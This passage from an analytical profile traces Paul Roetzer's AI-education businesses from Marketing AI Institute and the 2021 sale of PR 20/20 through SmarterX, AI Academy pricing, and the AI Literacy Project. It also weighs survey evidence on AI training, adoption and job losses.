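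That was a fair description of much of the program. The five Ps include predicting which customers will buy, which will leave and which ads will work on them, and the Institute promoted better predictions as a way to increase revenue. In his opening talk, Roetzer asked for personalization "without invasion of privacy", but none of the tasks in the five Ps addressed what would count as an invasion.

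Roetzer planned a bigger conference for July 2020, with regular tickets at $1,599. In early March he decided to cancel it because of the pandemic and spend the money on online courses instead of a single virtual event. The courses, called AI Academy for Marketers, went on sale in April 2020 for $999 a year, according to Marketing AI Institute's *Introducing AI Academy for Marketers*. The academy opened fully in July. The second MAICON was online only, in September 2021, and the conference returned to Cleveland in August 2022.

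The courses sold slowly at first. In 2021, Marketing AI Institute's *10 Million Reasons to Make AI Education Accessible for Marketers* reported just over 160 members, many of whom were paying for themselves because their employers weren't interested. At the full price, 160 members would bring in about $160,000 a year. Roetzer introduced a basic plan at $19 a month, or $228 a year. It would take about 700 members on that plan to bring in the same amount.

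He justified the cut with a survey the Institute had run with Drift, a software company. In the survey, 70% of marketers named a lack of education and training as a barrier to adopting AI, and only 14% said their employer offered any. The finding is plausible, but it suited the Institute, which sold training, and the respondents had chosen to take the Institute's AI assessment. More than 400 people began and 235 finished.

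By then the Institute had raised $1 million in a seed round, the first sizeable investment a young company takes from outsiders. The lead investor was Blue Cypress, a group of companies led by the technology entrepreneur Amith Nagarajan. The Institute has dated the round to both fall 2020 and spring 2021. It announced on May 10, 2021, that the round had closed (Marketing AI Institute, 2021), so the investors may have committed in the fall and completed the deal in the spring. In the same announcement, it introduced Cathy McPhillips, who had run marketing at the Content Marketing Institute, as chief growth officer.

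It also named Drift, HubSpot, MarketMuse and Persado, which all sold software to marketers, among the Institute's sponsors. The Institute was therefore advising people on which AI products to buy while taking money from companies that made them. It disclosed its sponsors, and Roetzer often criticized vendors' exaggerations, but readers had reason to treat the Institute's vendor recommendations with some caution.

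### The sale of PR 20/20

On August 31, 2021, Roetzer sold PR 20/20 to Blue Cypress. He wrote that other buyers had approached him dozens of times and that he had never seriously considered selling, but that this deal let him provide for his family and gave the agency more financial stability. He did not publish the price. Smart Business Dealmakers reported that Blue Cypress took full ownership. All full-time staff kept their jobs, and the agency was to keep its name and operate largely independently.

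The sale did not include the Marketing AI Institute, in which Blue Cypress was the lead investor. Roetzer stayed on as chief executive of both companies, now running the agency for Blue Cypress. He said he would concentrate on the agency's strategy, recruiting and use of AI, and hoped to make it a model for other agencies. His later biographies describe him as the agency's founder and senior advisor.

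PR 20/20 became Ready North on May 20, 2022, less than nine months after the sale. Ready North's *It's Official* (2022) explains that public relations had become only a small part of the agency's work, and that "North" refers to its origins in Cleveland.

### *Marketing Artificial Intelligence*

The book Roetzer had outlined in 2016, *Marketing Artificial Intelligence*, came out on June 28, 2022, with Kaput as co-author. Roetzer and Kaput (2022) argue that companies don't need a huge AI project, because "a little bit of AI can go a long way" toward making marketing more productive. They expect software to take over repetitive tasks that depend on data, while marketers keep the work that needs judgment and empathy. After chapters on the technology, the marketer-to-machine scale and how to get started, ten chapters each cover one area of marketing, from advertising to social media. The book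 also includes the five Ps, and readers could download the task-rating workbook and a form for assessing vendors.

The 2022 book presents a more cautious view of full automation than Roetzer did in 2017, when he wrote that self-running, self-improving systems were years away for most marketing tasks. The book's description says that marketing technology "may never achieve" such systems.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after publication, and parts of the book's approach soon became outdated. Roetzer had developed it when each AI product did one narrow job, so a marketer needed one tool for subject lines, another for ad copy and a third for social media posts. ChatGPT could draft all of these, so comparing vendors task by task became less useful, at least for writing. ChatGPT also weakened the division he had drawn between human and AI work when he told the 2017 audience that creative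 work would belong to people for the foreseeable future.

Diamond (2023), who teaches marketing at New York University, reviewed the book eight months after ChatGPT's release and still found it a practical, well-researched introduction. He was interested in how companies build relationships with customers, so he singled out planning, personalization and performance from the five Ps. He didn't single out production, the category that ChatGPT had changed most visibly, or discuss the new chatbots. His main reservation was that customers' engagement with a brand is partly emotional, and that companies risk their reputations as AI becomes involved in that part of the relationship.

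The task list has held up best because it starts with a company's work rather than with software. A company that had recorded how many hours it spent on reports, emails and blog posts could use the same list after ChatGPT's release and change only the ratings. The method also isn't specific to marketing, and the Institute later renamed its scale "Human-to-Machine".

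## SmarterX and the move from marketing to all office work, 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave people in every department a reason to learn about AI, and Roetzer widened his business to reach them. He had been teaching marketers about marketing software. By 2026 he was also selling courses through a newer company, SmarterX, for people in health care, insurance, finance and education.

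### From consulting arm to parent company

Roetzer's companies give two dates for the start of SmarterX. According to SmarterX's home page, *Accelerate AI Literacy and Transformation*, Roetzer introduced SmarterX in 2022 as the Institute's consulting arm and made it a separate company in 2024. SmarterX's *About Us* gives 2023 and describes it as a sister company from the start. The home page's account is better supported, because Roetzer wrote in January 2025 that he had "spun out SmarterX in 2024 to tell the story of AI beyond marketing".

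At first SmarterX mostly sold advice. Marketing AI Institute's *Accelerate AI Literacy and Transformation*, apparently an older page, describes SmarterX as a research and consulting firm whose engagements Roetzer led himself. By November 2026 the company offered only "limited consulting" and preferred products that reach many people at once. The change fits Roetzer's years of objecting to the sale of hours, because SmarterX can record a course once and sell it repeatedly, while consulting takes a person's time for every client.

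Roetzer now also cites AI as a reason not to bill by the hour. In a March 2026 episode of The Artificial Intelligence Show's *AI Answers*, he said that service firms that charge by the hour will undercut themselves as AI makes them faster. At the rate in his old press release example, an agency that cut a three-hour job to one hour would earn $150 instead of $450.

In early 2025, Marketing AI Institute's *SmarterX Just Launched The AI Literacy Project* still called SmarterX the Institute's "sister company". By August, SmarterX's *Introducing AI Academy 3.0* (2025) listed the Institute as one of SmarterX's three public business units, with AI Academy and the podcast. SmarterX now calls itself their parent company, while Ohio University's *Cathy McPhillips*, a profile of SmarterX's chief marketing officer, uses the looser term "parent brand".

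This looks like a reorganization of brands, not a sale. Roetzer ran both companies before and after the change, and a holding company, SmarterX Ventures, owned both when they were sister companies. None of these descriptions mentions Blue Cypress, which led the Institute's 2021 investment round, so Blue Cypress's current stake is unclear.

SmarterX's *Meet the Team* listed 16 people in early 2026. Several had worked with Roetzer at the agency, including Kaput, chief operating officer Tracy Lewis and director of research Taylor Radey. The team also includes a director of business account sales and a manager for channel partnerships, which reflects how much SmarterX now sells to employers.

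### The podcast and the free classes

Roetzer's podcast began as *The Marketing AI Show*, on which he planned to interview entrepreneurs and researchers. He recalled on the podcast in December 2025 that interviews were a lot of work and the show languished. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, he suggested to Kaput that they instead discuss the AI news they were already sharing every week. The podcast later became *The Artificial Intelligence Show*. A normal episode has three main topics and five to ten short items.

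Roetzer reported more than 400,000 downloads for 2024. If the show released about 50 episodes that year, it averaged roughly 8,000 downloads per episode, including any downloads of older episodes.

He has taught a free online class, Intro to AI, every month since November 2021. It consists of a half-hour talk and half an hour of questions. In 2024 he added a second free class, aimed at managers, on how to spread AI through a company in five steps:

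- set up an internal academy to train staff
- form an AI council
- write policies for using generative AI
- assess how AI will affect the company
- draw up a roadmap of AI projects for the next 12 to 18 months

SmarterX sells the first of these steps ready-made.

By the company's count, registrations for the two classes passed 30,000 by January 2025, 40,000 by December 2025 and 50,000 by March 2026. Roetzer said in the March episode that Intro to AI alone had "probably close to 60,000", but that episode's show notes list 50,000 for both classes, so the lower figure is safer. Fewer people attend than register. Roetzer said in December 2025 that Intro to AI usually gets more than 2,000 registrations and 1,000 to 1,500 attendees.

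Roetzer says he teaches for free because most workers are unprepared for AI and education about it should be "accessible to all". He is also open about the commercial benefits. He recommends Intro to AI to beginners, some of whom may go on to buy courses, and in June 2025 he said on The Artificial Intelligence Show that the podcast was "fundamental to our growth strategy".

Google Cloud sponsors the free classes and the podcast series in which Roetzer answers questions left over from them. Google sells AI to the kinds of companies whose staff attend, so it benefits if the classes make them want to use more of it. Roetzer often recommends Google's Gemini, usually alongside ChatGPT. His own company uses both, so the sponsorship may not be why he recommends Gemini, but it creates a conflict of interest similar to the one the Institute had when software vendors sponsored it.

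### What SmarterX sells

AI Academy, which the Institute launched for marketers in 2020, now sells courses to people in any office job. In November 2025 SmarterX said it had "thousands" of members and learners, without separating annual members from people who bought a single course. An annual membership costs an individual $999. Employers pay $399 per person for five to 99 people, $349 for 100 to 999, and $299 above that.

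The core courses cover the fundamentals of AI and how to run a first project and extend AI across a company. In a fall 2025 interview for Powered by Learning's *AI Literacy for All*, Kaput said the courses teach "frameworks, not prescriptions", because detailed instructions for a particular tool soon go out of date. The Academy covers the newest tools in a short weekly review. Learners earn a certificate by passing quizzes and a final exam, which test whether they know the material but not whether they can apply it at work. Kaput acknowledged that the Academy had no way to check whether learners had done the practical exercises.

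Roetzer charges at least $60,000 plus travel for a keynote speech, and SmarterX's half-day workshops start at $75,000, according to the company's home page in November 2026. The same page mentions his new book, *The AI Transformation Blueprint*.

The annual conference, MAICON, has stayed closer to marketing. Attendance more than doubled between 2019 and 2023, to over 700, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The institute's *MAICON Welcomes Attendees From Around the World* reports attendees from 19 countries in 2025, up from 12 in 2019. Agile Brand Guide's *MAICON 2026* lists the latest conference for October 13 to 15, 2026, in Cleveland.

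The 2026 speakers included Andrew Yang, who had warned about automation when he ran for US president, and the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose. Karen Hao, who had moderated the ethics panel in 2019, returned as the author of *Empire of AI*, a book critical of OpenAI. Marketing AI Institute's *MAICON 2027* lists a longer program for October 4 to 7, 2027, with a separate summit for chief marketing officers. A standard ticket will cost $2,299 at full price, up from $1,599 for the conference Roetzer canceled in 2020.

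SmarterX's newest product, AI Score, seems to be partly a response to a problem with selling courses in bulk. Roetzer said in December 2025 that companies often buy everyone a license for an AI tool and call it a transformation, although many employees hardly use it. He saw the same risk with AI Academy, where some employers had bought more than 100 places but still had to get people to take the courses and work differently afterward. He planned to give them more help with this in 2026.

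AI Score opened for public testing on November 13, 2026. It rates how ready a person or company is for AI and helps users decide what to do next. The sample result for a company covers eight areas, including strategy, data, governance and literacy. The idea goes back to Marketing Score and AI Score for Marketers, and like them, the new tool may rely on people's own ratings. SmarterX has an interest in the results, since a low score for literacy is a reason to buy its courses.

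### The AI Literacy Project

On January 24, 2025, Roetzer made the case for this teaching in *Accelerating AI Literacy for All* (Roetzer, 2025), which announced the AI Literacy Project. Kaput later described the project as almost a manifesto. They use "AI literacy" to mean knowing what AI is, what it can do and how to use it in one's own job. Several of the announcement's ten principles are general beliefs, for example that AI could greatly benefit humanity. Others commit SmarterX to something more specific, such as sharing its research openly and designing AI to support people. The principle that affects employers most directly is that they should move staff into work that helps the company grow instead of cutting jobs to increase profits.

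To show that training was scarce, the Institute cited its 2024 survey, in which 67% of respondents named a lack of education and training as a top barrier to adopting AI. That was three percentage points more than the year before, according to MarTech's *67% of marketers say lack of training is primary barrier to AI* (2024). The Institute also claimed that 75% of companies offered no AI training at all, which is wrong. MarketingProfs gives the full breakdown:

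| Does your company have AI education or training? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Yes | 26% |
| In development | 24% |
| No, and none in development | 47% |
| Not sure | 4% |

The Institute's 75% is the total of the last three rows, so it includes companies that were developing training and respondents who didn't know. Fewer than half said their company had no training in place or in development.

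The survey is also weak evidence about companies in general. The 1,784 respondents were marketing and business professionals whom the Institute reached through its own audience between March and July 2024, and 64% were directors or more senior. People who follow an AI education company probably care more than most about training, but their employers may also be further ahead than average, so it's hard to say which way the results are skewed.

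Employers seem to be offering more training. The share of respondents whose employer offered any rose from 14% in 2021 to 32% in 2025, although the surveys didn't reach the same people (Roetzer, *AI Academy by SmarterX 3.0*, 2025). But in 2025, 51% of chief executives, founders and presidents told the Institute that a lack of training wasn't a problem (MarTech, *Marketers have lots of AI, but not enough direction*, 2025).

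Roetzer planned the project in three phases, and SmarterX delivered most of the first two.

| Phase | The plan in early 2025 | What SmarterX delivered |
|---|---|---|
| One | Add two course series, worth $1,498 separately, to the $999 membership in January | Members got access at once |
| Two | Launch a new learning platform, tool reviews, and courses by industry and department in spring | New courses began on August 19, 2025, and the platform opened on November 13 |
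| Three | Add courses for executives and for particular careers and types of business from fall | Still to come in fall 2025, and missing from Roetzer's list of Academy courses in March 2026 |

The second phase was about half a year late. By March 2026 the Academy had courses for six industries, and SmarterX added one for education that June. The plan also included a more ambitious feature, software that would recommend courses to each learner based on their role, department and industry. Roetzer was already advertising "personalized learning journeys" in March 2026, but SmarterX included them in a preview of the Academy's "next phase" that November, so the feature was probably still unfinished.

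The prices don't fit the goal of affordable education very well. Employers that buy 1,000 or more places pay less than a third of the individual price for each one, and the $19-a-month plan that the Institute introduced in 2021 is no longer available. The Academy now offers far more for the money, and beginners can still take the free classes. But the project is meant to help people whose employers offer no training, and they face the highest price for the full program.

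### Adoption and AGI

When Roetzer started the Institute in 2016, he expected everyone to be using AI by 2020. He thought he could then drop "AI" from the name, because marketing conferences would cover it anyway. He changed his mind in spring 2021 after reading *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz's book about the researchers behind modern AI. He concluded that he had overestimated how quickly people would adopt AI and underestimated its total effect on business and society. He now says this was when he decided to sell his agency, though he didn't emphasize this reason when he announced the sale.

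He told this story in December 2025, when a listener asked which of his predictions he would correct, and estimated that he had been wrong by about half a decade. In the same episode he recalled a Gallup poll in which about 10% of office workers used AI every day. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) put daily use among all US employees at 16% in the third quarter of 2026, while 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year. He had expected most people to use AI routinely at work by 2020, and although it has spread widely, they still don't, so even his corrected estimate seems generous. The other half of his correction is still a forecast, since nobody can yet measure AI's total effect.

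Roetzer said he would struggle to name anything he had got badly wrong since 2022. He pointed out that his 2022 book, published before ChatGPT, had a section on what would happen once AI could write like a person. That is a fair point, although the section reversed his 2017 view of creative work.

His view of AGI changed more. In the 2016 post that launched the Institute, he set it aside as something from films. In January 2025 he wrote that many researchers seemed increasingly confident that AI would soon match or even surpass people at most intellectual tasks. He didn't claim to know they were right, but he told Kaput that if they were, society needed "a far greater sense of urgency". In March 2026 he said he had talked to the leaders of many major companies and had yet to find one that was prepared.

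Roetzer recognizes that the case for training doesn't depend on AGI. He argues that the race to build more powerful AI is changing industries whether or not anyone achieves AGI, and a company can benefit from learning to use the tools it already has. It is less clear how much training would help if AGI did arrive, since software that could do most intellectual work as well as people might not require trained users. Roetzer, who was selling the courses, nevertheless told prospective members in July 2025 that people who learned to use AI would be ten times as productive as their peers in the near term and have the highest earning power. He offered no evidence for the figure.

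### Jobs

In June 2025 Roetzer called job losses from AI "inevitable", but he hoped that new companies would make up for some of them. AI can give a founder cheap advice on law, finance and operations, which he had lacked when he opened PR 20/20, and it lets a few people build what used to take ten. He admitted that each company would need fewer employees but thought there would be more companies. If three people can do the work of ten, it would take more than three times as many companies to employ the same number of people, and all of those companies would need customers.

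For existing companies, he recommends trying to grow before cutting staff. The AI roadmap he teaches includes projects to save time and projects to find new products and markets, so that employees whose time is saved still have work to do. A company may struggle to grow fast enough for this. If AI lets each employee produce 25% more, the company has to sell 25% more to keep everyone busy.

Roetzer's observations give some reason to doubt that many companies will do this. In June 2025 a listener asked whether he had seen any company use the savings from AI to give staff shorter weeks or better benefits, and he answered, "I haven't." He thought small businesses still owned by their founders were the most likely to try, because they have no outside investors pressing for profits. Later that year he said on The Artificial Intelligence Show that companies were openly admitting they would need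 far fewer people in marketing, sales and service even if they grew.

Marketers have also become more worried. In the Institute's 2025 survey, 53% expected AI to eliminate more marketing jobs than it created over the next three years, up from 40% two years earlier.

The evidence so far for the general loss of jobs that Roetzer expects is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests other causes.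 Neither study shows a general loss of jobs, but Roetzer gave no date for it, and the American gap could be an early sign.

A study of 22,000 US companies is more encouraging for his advice to grow first. It found that companies spending heavily on AI were adding staff faster than their peers, according to a *Financial Times* report listed in Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026). AI may have helped these companies grow, or companies that were already growing may have had more money for both software and staff.
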